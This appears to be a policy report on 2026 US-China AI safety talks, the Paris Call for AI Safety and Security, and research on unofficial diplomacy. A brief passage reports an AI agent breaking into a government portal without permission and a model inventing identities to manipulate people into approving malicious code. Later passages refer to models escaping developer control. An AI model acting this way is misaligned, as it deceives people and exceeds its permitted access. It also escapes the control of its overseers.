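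On 20 November, Bessent announced a more concrete agreement between the presidents, to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne quotes him giving two versions of it: that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks a target by itself in an existing war would break the first rule but might comply with the second.

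Even the weaker version would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese government has not clearly confirmed it. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but did not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding would work. American diplomats in Geneva had spent that week arguing for voluntary guidelines on autonomous weapons, so the administration probably did not intend to accept a binding rule. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

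### Why the governments started talking again

Before leaving office, Jake Sullivan told the incoming Trump team that it should continue the dialogue on AI, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. The new administration did not do so for more than a year.

One change was that AI models had become more capable, especially at cyberattacks. A May essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, cited Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast capabilities were growing. In June an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. In August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. After a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic over the race to superintelligence, the heads of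 OpenAI and Anthropic called for stricter regulation.

Both governments at first treated these warnings as a trick by the other side. Trump called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while China's leadership and Chinese-backed media accused Anthropic's chief executive of "fearmongering" to help the United States. The danger from criminals and terrorists was easier to discuss because neither government had to suspect the other of causing it. Bessent emphasised it in May, and Xi spoke in September of guarding together against "misuse or malicious use".

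The Americans also believed they were ahead, which probably made talks easier to defend at home. In November Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of AI chips. But this confidence also limits what the Americans will offer, because a government that expects to win has less reason to accept restrictions. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

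The leaders' meetings best explain when the talks took place. After the May agreement, months passed without any announced talks, until officials met three days before Xi's visit began. They tied the next exchange to the next time the presidents would be in the same place. The summer's incidents may also have added urgency. The deadline set by Xi's visit would also explain why the talks produced so little, since officials can agree to open a channel much faster than they can agree on when to use it.

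### What the experts supplied

On 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua published a short list of things the two governments could do. She thought a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects on which both sides clearly shared a risk. Two days later Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, suggested a similar list. Their proposals look a good deal like what followed:

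| Experts' proposal, May 2026 | Official position by the end of November |
|---|---|
| A way to communicate about AI incidents (Xiao, Cai) | Agreed in September, with no published details |
| Technical exchange on testing models (Xiao, Cai) | Bessent expected it; no published result |
| Talks on terminology and types of risk (Xiao) | No shared terms published |
| Joint or parallel exercises based on scenarios (Xiao) | None announced |
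| Shared detection methods for deepfakes (Cai) | None announced |

This resemblance does not show that the governments took their ideas from outside experts. Neither government credited an outside group in its September text, and neither has since cited a memo or draft that used an expert's wording. An official could also easily have thought of the incident channel without reading anything by Xiao, since Berkowitz notes that people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone".

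The theory also fits slightly awkwardly with who proposed the alert system. According to Stan, it was the Americans, though the closest written list came from a Chinese expert. Her ideas could have reached Bessent through American participants in the Tsinghua dialogue or through her own government. But the officials INHR's American participants described briefing were at the Pentagon, and the Treasury ran these talks.

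The dialogues may have helped less directly, by giving both countries people who had already worked through the problem. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of the Brookings-Tsinghua series. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes scenario exercises on sorting AI risks into tiers, and work on what each side means by "loss of control". A government that wanted to define a reportable incident could start from those tiers. In another text, CISS warns that a country could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that risk is the main argument for having a channel.

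In October 2025, a separate group of experts reached a written consensus that AI creates systemic risks no country can handle alone. The National Committee on US-China Relations published it (NCUSCR, 2026). Bessent gave his November speech on the dialogue to the same committee, which shows that the committee had access to him, but he was presenting a policy the governments had already agreed on.

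### What an incident channel needs

By late November the governments had not explained what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and whether the channel works depends on these details.

The hardest part is defining which incidents to report. The American proposal covered incidents that threaten national security, and EconoTimes reports that Bessent thinks each side should promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models". The OpenAI agent that entered the Australian portal is hard to classify because the model was American, the victim was neither American nor Chinese, and it isn't obvious that the break-in threatened Chinese security. Open-weight models are harder still. If a criminal in a third country uses a downloaded Chinese model to attack a hospital, the developer may not know about it. So a channel in which each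 country reports on its own models would help least with the non-state users Bessent was worried about in May.

Negotiators also have to choose how broad to make the definition. Suppose developers in the two countries record 1,000 strange events a year, of which five are dangerous. A definition that catches all five, but also 5 per cent of the harmless ones, would produce about 55 alerts, of which 50 would be false. Officials would soon stop treating alerts as urgent. A stricter definition would prevent this but might miss one of the five. Defining which events to report was easier in the old nuclear agreements. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and few harmless events fit that description.

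A crisis line between governments works only if somebody answers it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined. A line to a duty officer with standing permission to receive technical warnings is more useful than one to a minister who needs political approval to answer. The officer would also need someone on call who understands the AI model involved, and that person usually works for a company.

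If governments set a deadline for warning each other of an incident, each country would also need a domestic deadline for developers, because a company usually learns of an incident first. If the company takes ten days to investigate and tell its own government, requiring governments to warn each other within an hour saves very little time. The domestic deadline would run from when the developer first has good reason to think something is wrong.

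The governments also need a reason to report. Suppose admitting an incident does a government 2 points of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, and being wrongly blamed for an attack does it 30 points of harm. If a warning would prevent the mistake, the government should send one when the chance of being blamed is above 2/30, or about 7 per cent. If the other side keeps warnings confidential, the harm from admitting an incident might fall to 1 point and the threshold to about 3 per cent. If politicians there use each warning to demand new sanctions, that harm might rise to 6 points, and the government would stay silent unless the chance of blame exceeded 20 per cent.

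This suggests that governments would mostly report incidents whose effects had already crossed the border, where the other side was likely to notice. They would have little reason to report a model that tried to escape its developer's control inside a laboratory, though that is the warning a rival running similar experiments would most need. A separate promise to share such findings, perhaps without naming the company, might help, but it would depend more on goodwill than the rest of the channel does.

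### How much the talks should attempt

The least demanding approach is what Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safeguards without waiting for a joint agreement. This avoids the distrust that ruined the 2024 meeting, and it works well for precautions that a country would want anyway, such as protecting models from theft. It is less suited to precautions that slow a developer down, because each government will want to know that the other is accepting a similar slowdown.

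The argument from Brookings is that officials should compare how they understand and test for risks, and leave negotiating limits for later. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers an October discussion at Brookings about how to run the new dialogue. If Chinese officials regard every proposed limit as a trap, as Sullivan believes, it makes sense to begin without proposing any. The September texts follow this approach. Its weakness is that two governments can exchange views for years without finding out whether either would give anything up.

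Chinese experts mostly want a narrow agenda too, but with conditions. Cai insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also worries that Washington could use safety as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models and the movement of scientists. Unlike Kratsios, she thinks governance must include developing countries, not just the leading powers. Her Tsinghua colleague Sun Chenghao is more ambitious and would extend the Lima principle to Britain, France and Russia, and add detailed procedures for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear systems.

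Some Americans think the talks themselves are a mistake. Kratsios accepts dialogue but fears it will grow into "a globalist scheme of control". The hawks Kimmel describes suspect China of using long negotiations to delay action. Trump aimed his remark about a conspiracy at people who wanted to slow AI down, but the reasoning is similar: whatever restrains American companies helps their Chinese rivals. This objection is hard to apply to the dialogue, which so far has not restrained any company. It would have more force against an unverifiable agreement to pause or limit training.

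### Chips for safety

The sharpest disagreement is over export controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The presidents did not resolve this dispute, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

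Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening the controls in return for a safety pact. Domino Theory, which reports his view, also cites Paul Triolo's response to an Anthropic policy memo that combined stricter controls with deeper safety talks. Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, argues that publicly describing Chinese AI as a product of theft and loopholes will make "technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

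Bessent takes the opposite view. He calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and he says competition would not affect the understanding on military AI. The November meeting gives him some support, since Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety three days after the new restrictions. But Xi gives up little by talking, and his willingness to talk is weak evidence of whether China would accept inspections or limits while the controls remain.

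If the United States sold China chips in exchange for safety measures, China would keep the chips even if it later broke its promise. Selling them in batches would help. Suppose the chips are worth 100 points to China, and it would gain 30 by abandoning the measures. If the Americans deliver all the chips at once, China has a reason to abandon the measures afterwards. If they deliver ten batches worth 10 points each, and abandoning the measures gains China 3 points per period, breaking the promise gains it 3 points but loses it a batch worth 10. China's incentive to comply ends when the last batch arrives, so the sales would have to continue for as long as the safety measures did. The Americans would also need some way to check that China was carrying out the measures.

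The United States would have to offer chips that China wants. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips they can buy with a licence, because China is trying to build its own. The United States would therefore get little in return for offering more of them. A serious offer would have to include better chips, which American officials most want to keep.

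## The Nordic, Canadian and French initiative and the 2026 Paris Call

On 21 September 2026, two days before Xi began his visit to Washington, the leaders of Norway and Finland published an appeal for control of frontier AI. Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted a meeting at which several governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The leaders arranged most of this themselves, over dinner, by phone and by text message, which raises the question of what they would need an independent convenor for.

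### A dinner in Rovaniemi

Macron had been lobbying governments and AI companies since at least June, when France hosted the G7 summit at Evian. He urged the wealthy democracies to regulate advanced AI together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said countries needed an "international forum" to draw up the rules (Newsday, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended the same working lunch as Altman, according to SecurityWeek.

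The week before the summit, the Trump administration had stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models. Macron was glad that American officials recognised the danger, but he called their reaction "strictly nationalist". The order also gave allies a selfish reason to want common rules, since Washington had shown that it could cut them off. The leaders did little at the summit to establish such rules. They discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but Tanner and colleagues note that the summit texts did not even mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme.

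By mid-September, Evan Hubinger, a team leader at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and over 1,000 American AI workers had signed an appeal to slow down. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was already phoning colleagues abroad. He argued that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products.

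The idea of a joint appeal came up about a week before publication, at a dinner for European leaders in Rovaniemi, northern Finland, that was officially about the Arctic. Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, agreed to lead the appeal. Digi.no's *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026) describes a hectic week of calls, including one in which UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the plan.

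Støre also texted Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in." In *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) add that Carney was discussing AI regulation with Macron at about the same time on St. Pierre and Miquelon, French islands off Newfoundland.

### What the appeal asked for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is a two-page text with three requests. Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

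The leaders did not say what those thresholds would be or who would measure them. The verb "convene" also caused some confusion. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) says in its Norwegian summary that the institution would summon states that cross the limits, which makes it sound much more like a court.

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries backed the appeal at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included two Finns, the president of the European Commission, and the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on this first list. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, so either another country had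 joined or the count included Finland twice.

France's absence is odd, given how closely Macron was working with Carney. Macron may have preferred to keep his own efforts separate. Støre would not say whether the UN or a smaller group should take the appeal forward. He did say that the French-led G7 was working on ideas, and that any agreement there would include the United States.

The leaders also had different institutions in mind. Støre compared AI to nuclear technology, for which governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency and its inspectors. Carney proposed a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board has no inspectors or treaty. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards there and apply them at home. A similar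 body for AI could start work quickly because no parliament would have to ratify it. But the financial board's standards would matter far less if its members didn't include the United States and China.

On 23 September the UN Security Council met to discuss AI at the request of France, which held the Council's presidency that month. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the meeting was prompted by the summer's incidents with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including the attack on Hugging Face (Puel, 2026, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle*).

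Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue joined by video. They were invited, since the Council cannot compel executives to attend, although Barrot writes of summoning them. He calls the session the first step in an "irreversible" effort at regulation. The United States and China can each veto a resolution, so the Council was a better place to publicise the problem than to regulate it.

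### What the signatories promised in Paris

On 14 October Macron devoted a whole meeting of his defence council to AI, according to *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026). Three weeks later, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he had invited researchers, practitioners and people from industry to the Élysée presidential palace on 9 November. About 50 people took part, in Paris or online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

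The result is a declaration with no legal force. How much it asks of anyone depends on the verbs, which vary a good deal in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026):

| Subject | Who promises | Wording | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluating models | All signatories | "committed to establishing" | No date |
| Publishing test results | All signatories | "agree to publish" | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
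| Safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| Disclosing capabilities and known risks | Developers | "Commit to disclose" | No common format or deadline for developers |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | "support", "where appropriate" | Must fit existing arrangements |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Only operations "within their control" |
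| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" | No action |
| Responsibility for large-scale damage | Governments | "recognize the need" | No new law |
| Incident reporting | All signatories | "recognize the value of strengthening" | Will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Governments | "commit to offer" confidential channels | No date |

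The promise on shutdowns is the most useful. It covers training and internal use, so it applies to models that a company has not released. But it cannot help with a copy that has escaped to another computer, which is when people would most want to shut a model down.

The promise of strict compliance with safety standards is weaker than it sounds, because companies in a country without standards have nothing to comply with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft answer first to American authorities, and the American government did not sign. The promise still has some force, because these companies must also obey the rules of other countries where they sell their products. But France's own record is not encouraging. Loupia points out that the National Assembly had not debated a cybersecurity law in full session almost two years after the EU's deadline for it.

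The Paris text is weaker than the September appeal on two points. Støre and Stubb had asked for mandatory testing, while developers in Paris agreed to support independent evaluation only where appropriate. The appeal also proposed an international institution, which the Paris text replaced with an exploration of "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The obvious explanation is that no company had to sign the September appeal. In return for the softer wording, Macron got promises from the companies, which the September leaders had not.

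The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Élysée's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification" to that list, so officials seem to have been editing the text until late. None of the specific commitments includes a method of verification.

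The signatories promised a "structured framework for cooperation" but did not name a secretariat, an official in charge or a date for another meeting. Even the Global Call for AI Red Lines had given governments a deadline. The Paris text mentions an existing international network of government bodies that measure and evaluate AI, but only to recognise the role it "can play".

### Who signed and who did not

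The Canadian government's list, published on the day of the meeting, has six states. By the next day the Dutch list had nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It includes the United Kingdom, which refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, but not China, which signed it.

Nine companies are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four research and policy groups: LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French foreign policy institute Ifri.

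Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers are missing. The United States is also missing, although Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussion. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments from everyone, but that can't meaningfully include the American government.

Only five of the 20 countries behind the September appeal had signed in Paris by 10 November. Germany, Australia and Singapore were among the 15 that had not. This suggests that the two documents have overlapping groups of supporters rather than one steadily growing coalition. The low number may mean little, though, because the declaration stayed open for signature and a government invited to a meeting on Monday may need more than a day to approve a text.

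### Did outsiders have a role?

There is no public evidence that an outside organisation drafted either text, formally advised on it or hosted the meeting behind it. The September appeal came from a leaders' dinner and two leaders' offices, and the November meeting took place in Macron's palace. Researchers attended that meeting and may have suggested wording, but attending or signing the declaration does not show that they wrote it.

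The most obvious candidate is the Paris Peace Forum, which holds an annual conference on global problems. Its 2026 conference opened on the day of the Paris Call and had AI as one of its main topics. A year earlier, two of its staff had joined Yoshua Bengio in urging mid-sized economies to work together on advanced AI, according to the Forum's *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI* (2025). But nothing published connects that proposal to the Paris Call, which is about making models safe. The proposal was about helping countries build their own frontier models so that they would not have to choose between "dependence and weakness".

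Outsiders did influence the agenda. Støre said that warnings from AI companies had led him to call his colleagues. This evidence is unusually direct because he said so before the appeal existed, but it doesn't show that anyone who arranged a meeting had the same influence as those who gave the warnings.

These leaders had little need for the services that convenors usually offer. Støre did not need an introduction to Carney. Most of the governments involved were on good terms, so they could meet anywhere, and they wanted public credit for the initiative, not deniability. Their texts were also short and non-binding. The Cold War go-betweens and the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue dealt with governments that distrusted each other and so had much more use for a private channel.

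The governments that signed will need more help if they try to carry out their commitments. To publish test results in a "standardized format", somebody has to specify the number of attempts, the skill of the attacker and the safeguards in place. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2 per cent of attempts. Someone who makes 50 independent attempts then has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, of succeeding at least once. If one company published the first figure and another the second, readers would think the second model far more dangerous even though the two were equally safe. Britain can ask its own AI Security Institute for help with these specifications. Sierra Leone probably has far fewer specialists to call on, and may prefer a draft from scientists to one from a larger government or a company.

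Macron's access to American companies was as good as any convenor's, since he had already hosted the heads of three of them for lunch. The organisers of the Singapore Consensus and the IDAIS meetings have better access to Chinese companies. They already know whom to invite, and a Chinese engineer can discuss a testing method with them without appearing to endorse a Western declaration.

Leaders also leave office. The French constitution prevents Macron from standing again in 2027, and an initiative that depends on personal contacts is vulnerable to such departures. An outside body can keep the drafts and the contacts, but this only partly makes up for turnover in government. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has continued through three American administrations, but it couldn't make the second Trump administration resume official talks until that administration wanted to.

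### The American alternative

The United States offers its partners a different alliance, Pax Silica, which focuses on AI supply chains. On 12 November Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to expand it into a wider economic security pact and have the new version endorsed in San Francisco that Sunday. EU countries objected to vague definitions, the language about superintelligence and possible limits on their freedom to regulate.

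Europeans have reason to object to vague wording here, even though it helped governments to sign the Paris Call, because a government has more to lose in an economic pact. A partner that reads too much into a declaration that creates no duties does little damage, but in a pact it might later argue that a European testing rule breaks the agreement. The American and Chinese texts had already differed over the word "superintelligence" in September, and the word is awkward for the EU to adopt because its own law regulates AI under other names.

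Pax Silica also has a connection to chips, which the Paris coalition lacks. A government that depends on American hardware may hesitate to make tests compulsory for American models. Governments don't formally have to choose between the two groups, but a supply agreement may take priority over a statement of principle whenever they conflict.

European governments have mixed motives. In Dublin that week, EU leaders discussed how to build up Europe's AI industry and develop it responsibly, with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and Geoffrey Hinton taking part (Euronews' *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026)). Any strict rule for frontier models would also apply to Mistral if the company succeeds.

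### Smaller steps after Paris

On 12 November the British and Norwegian ministers for AI and digitalisation, Kanishka Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a statement of intent in Oslo. According to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they "committed to explore" six areas of cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterpart, AI Norway, would share methods for testing models and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The ministers also want the two countries' work on international rules to be more compatible.

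Much of the rest of the statement covers computing infrastructure, semiconductors and joint development of AI for the armed forces, none of which concerns restraint. The statement creates no legal obligations and depends on available resources, but it names a ministry in each country to coordinate the work, which the Paris signatories did not do.

*Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that Norway's government was also preparing an AI safety strategy in October. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027 (Nordic Defence Sector, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*, 2026). That gives the subject a year of scheduled meetings, although none of the countries involved is home to a leading frontier developer.

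Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. This is the most ambitious of the follow-on plans because the United States and China both belong to the G20. It will also be the hardest to carry out, since the G20 normally works by consensus.

### A norm for others, or a club without the main powers?

The case for the coalition is that somebody has to write the first version of a standard, and the coalition can do that now and let others join later, as the states behind the landmine ban did. Micaelsen more or less conceded that an appeal is weak when an NRK presenter asked him what one would change. He replied that governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic tool available, because a few companies in a few countries were doing the leading research.

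This could plausibly work. If OpenAI and Anthropic start publishing comparable test results, they will have a commercial reason to want Google and Meta to do the same. If a government later wants to make publication compulsory, copying a format that companies already use will be much easier than inventing one. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain appeared on the list within a day, and two of the most important American developers signed without waiting for their government.

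The case against the Paris Call is that neither of the states where companies build most frontier models has joined. Company signatures fill only part of this gap. A company can abandon its commitment after a quarter of poor results, and no signatory government could order it to stop training a model unless the company is based there. The Paris Call also has fewer companies than the 2024 Seoul commitments, whose 16 signatories included Google, Meta and China's Zhipu. None of the Paris Call's companies is Chinese, and it sets no shared limits on risk either.

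On the evidence so far, the critics are closer to the truth. The leaders moved remarkably fast, but they were working with governments that already agreed, and they asked for less once companies were involved. Adoption of the common evaluation framework would be a fairer test of the coalition than its list of signatures, because Google or a Chinese developer could use the same methods without signing anything.

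## Research on whether unofficial diplomacy works and agreements last

The leaders behind the Paris Call had little need of a convenor. When outsiders did take part in an agreement, researchers can rarely say exactly what they changed. Researchers have been trying to measure this since the 1990s, mostly by studying wars. They have better evidence that unofficial dialogues help negotiators learn than that the dialogues affect what negotiators agree to. Other researchers study whether treaties change anything after governments sign them, and their results are discouraging outside trade and finance.

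### Why influence is hard to show

Unofficial meetings are usually confidential, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from the organisers, who need to show their funders results. Organisers also have little reason to write about a dialogue that achieved nothing. For example, if ten of 100 dialogues led to an agreement, organisers might publish accounts of eight of those ten but only nine of the other 90. A reader would then find eight successes in 17 and conclude that dialogues work about half the time, when the true rate is 10 per cent.

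Officials might also have made the same decision without any help, and even the people involved often can't tell whether they would have. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, asked people who had worked on talks about Yemen and Syria how to track the influence of an unofficial dialogue. One replied that an idea goes through "so many iterations" that nobody could say where the result came from. Another asked whether it counts as success if official negotiators adopt a document and their talks then stall.

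Tracking influence can also do harm. One interviewee warned that monitoring must not put participants in danger, and another said that the people involved in some dialogues don't want any connection to official talks. A convenor may therefore have good reasons for offering no evidence of influence, but outsiders can't distinguish this from having had no influence.

### What each method can prove

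The most direct way to test whether unofficial diplomacy works is to trace an idea from an unofficial meeting to an official decision. Paffenholz and Hashem quote a definition by Ronald Fisher, a leading researcher on unofficial workshops. The definition separates effects on participants, such as changed attitudes, from outcomes, such as a framework for negotiation. Outcomes are easier to trace because somebody usually writes them down.

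Unusual wording is the best clue that officials drafting a treaty had read a dialogue's draft. Suppose officials who had read the draft would have a 30 per cent chance of repeating an odd phrase from it, and officials who had not would have a 1 per cent chance of using the same phrase. Finding the phrase in the treaty would raise the probability that they had read the draft from 50 per cent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.01), or about 97 per cent. But this is evidence only of where the words came from, since the officials might have written a similar clause anyway.

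Researchers can also follow participants' careers, since participants sometimes become negotiators or ministers. Such a career shows that ideas from the dialogue had a route into government. It is weak evidence that the dialogue had an effect, because organisers invite people who already seem likely to reach senior posts.

Official mentions are even easier to count. The UN envoy for Syria mentioned the Women's Advisory Board, a UN-sponsored group of Syrian women, in every statement he made to the Security Council in 2021, but a diplomat can mention advisers without following their advice.

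A second method compares similar cases to find out when transfer happens, and it works only if the researcher includes failures. The third is to ask what would have happened without the dialogue. Historians look for what officials had already planned. For example, the Soviet offer of three inspections predated the London Pugwash conference. Statisticians compare large numbers of conflicts. Neither group can observe what would have happened, and nobody can randomly assign rival governments to a dialogue.

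### Kelman, Fisher and the road to Oslo

In the 1980s, Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, began bringing together people close to Israeli decision-makers and people close to the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). In his confidential workshops, participants explored each other's needs and looked for solutions that both sides could accept. The workshops were not negotiations, but participants were supposed to take the ideas back into political debate at home.

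Kelman (1995), in *Contributions of an unofficial conflict resolution effort to the Israeli-Palestinian breakthrough*, assessed how his workshops had contributed to the 1993 Oslo agreement. He knew the participants and what they had said better than any outside researcher could, but he was evaluating his own work. Demirdöğen, in *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution*, also considers the workshops influential in the period before official negotiations. The Oslo talks began in a separate channel, sponsored by Norway, between Israeli academics and people affiliated with the PLO, so Kelman's workshops could have influenced them only indirectly.

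Fisher's 2005 study compared nine long and violent conflicts in which third parties had run similar workshops. He found that these efforts often helped peacebuilding more widely, according to Çuhadar and Dayton's *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (2012). His 2007 article, *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation*, compares five cases from the stage before official talks begin.

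All five were successes, as the title indicates, so they can show how workshops and official mediation fit together, but not how often the combination fails. Suppose eight of ten successful peace processes began with workshops, but so did 32 of 40 failed ones. The success rate would then be 20 per cent both with workshops (8 out of 40) and without them (2 out of 10).

Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli-Palestinian initiatives on water and Jerusalem. The initiatives had more effect on the negotiation process, mainly through what negotiators learned, than on the outcome. In the one case she found where ideas did reach the outcome, the organisers had transferred them effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will.

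A convenor controls only the first of these three conditions. If each independently had a 50% chance of being met, all three would be met one time in eight. Perfecting the transfer strategy would raise that to one in four. Çuhadar also found that transfer suffered when people and ideas from the dialogues reached one side's negotiators more than the other's.

Çuhadar and Dayton then surveyed the whole field, listing 79 Israeli-Palestinian initiatives between 1992 and 2004 and interviewing many of the organisers. In 38 of these, elites or professionals worked on concrete proposals, while 27 tried to improve relationships between ordinary people. The number aimed at concrete proposals fell from 28 in the years after Oslo to nine after the second Palestinian uprising began in 2000, although the later period was shorter.

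Organisers put most of their effort into inviting the right people, usually a mix of experts and politically influential people. But most organisers had only a vague idea of how these people would change policy afterwards, and showed little interest in learning how officials made decisions. Çuhadar and Dayton concluded that the field's beliefs about what makes transfer work "have yet to be validated."

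An Israeli organisation that had run a dialogue on the future of Jerusalem lobbied the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000. The mediators tried out some of its ideas in the negotiations, but the summit still ended without an agreement.

Peter Jones worries in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that, without an agreed definition and rigorous standards, the field is open to amateurish and even destructive practice, and that critics can condemn all of it by picking unrepresentative cases. Supporters can likewise praise all of it by picking Oslo, which is also unrepresentative.

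A funder's files may give a fairer sample, because they should include projects that nobody thought worth writing about. USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues Evidence Review Paper* describes a review of more than 100 dialogue projects that the institute had funded. The institute commissioned the review in 2016 to learn how the projects' effects spread beyond the participants, though it was examining its own spending.

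### When official talks have stalled

The Yemen and Syria study is useful for AI diplomacy because official negotiations in both wars had largely stopped. Paffenholz and Hashem held 28 interviews with 31 people between October 2020 and August 2021, then tested their findings in two workshops with 25 participants. Unofficial dialogues in both countries were meant to influence the official talks but mostly failed to do so.

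Many of the interviewees had organised, funded or attended these dialogues and so had an incentive to report successes, which makes their pessimism more believable. They could give few detailed examples of effective transfer, and none of those involved an initiative that women led or took part in. They also complained of irregular funding and of convenors who didn't coordinate their messages. But the main obstacle was the lack of progress in official talks. One participant in Syria said, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product."

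American and Chinese AI experts were in a similar position between May 2024 and September 2026. They could refine a glossary or a scenario, but their governments held no official dialogue in which to use it.

Paffenholz and Hashem also compared what academics say convenors can pass to officials with what their interviewees mentioned. Both groups listed research, recommendations and skills, but only the academics listed a draft peace agreement. The interviewees may have thought it was too early for one, or that they lacked the standing to offer it. Either way, officials seem to adopt complete drafts from convenors less often than the academic literature suggests.

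### Official and combined mediation

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first large statistical comparison of official and unofficial mediation. Official mediators tended to be the most effective because they had more leverage and resources. But official and unofficial mediators working together could do better than either alone.

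The conflicts that attract mediators are not a random sample, and Böhmelt used a statistical correction for this. Governments may also take the conflicts that are easier to settle and leave the harder ones to private mediators, and this selection may be harder to correct for. Suppose every mediator settles half of the easy conflicts and a tenth of the hard ones. If officials take 80 easy conflicts and 20 hard ones, they settle 42 in 100. If private mediators take 20 easy ones and 80 hard ones, they settle 18. Officials then appear more than twice as successful, even though the two groups are equally skilled.

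Even so, Carter's threats at Camp David make the result on leverage easy to believe. The finding on combined efforts is more encouraging for AI convenors, most of whom want to prepare or support official talks, not replace them. But it comes from conflicts that already had mediators, and it may not apply to a technology race in which nobody is fighting.

### What happens after governments sign

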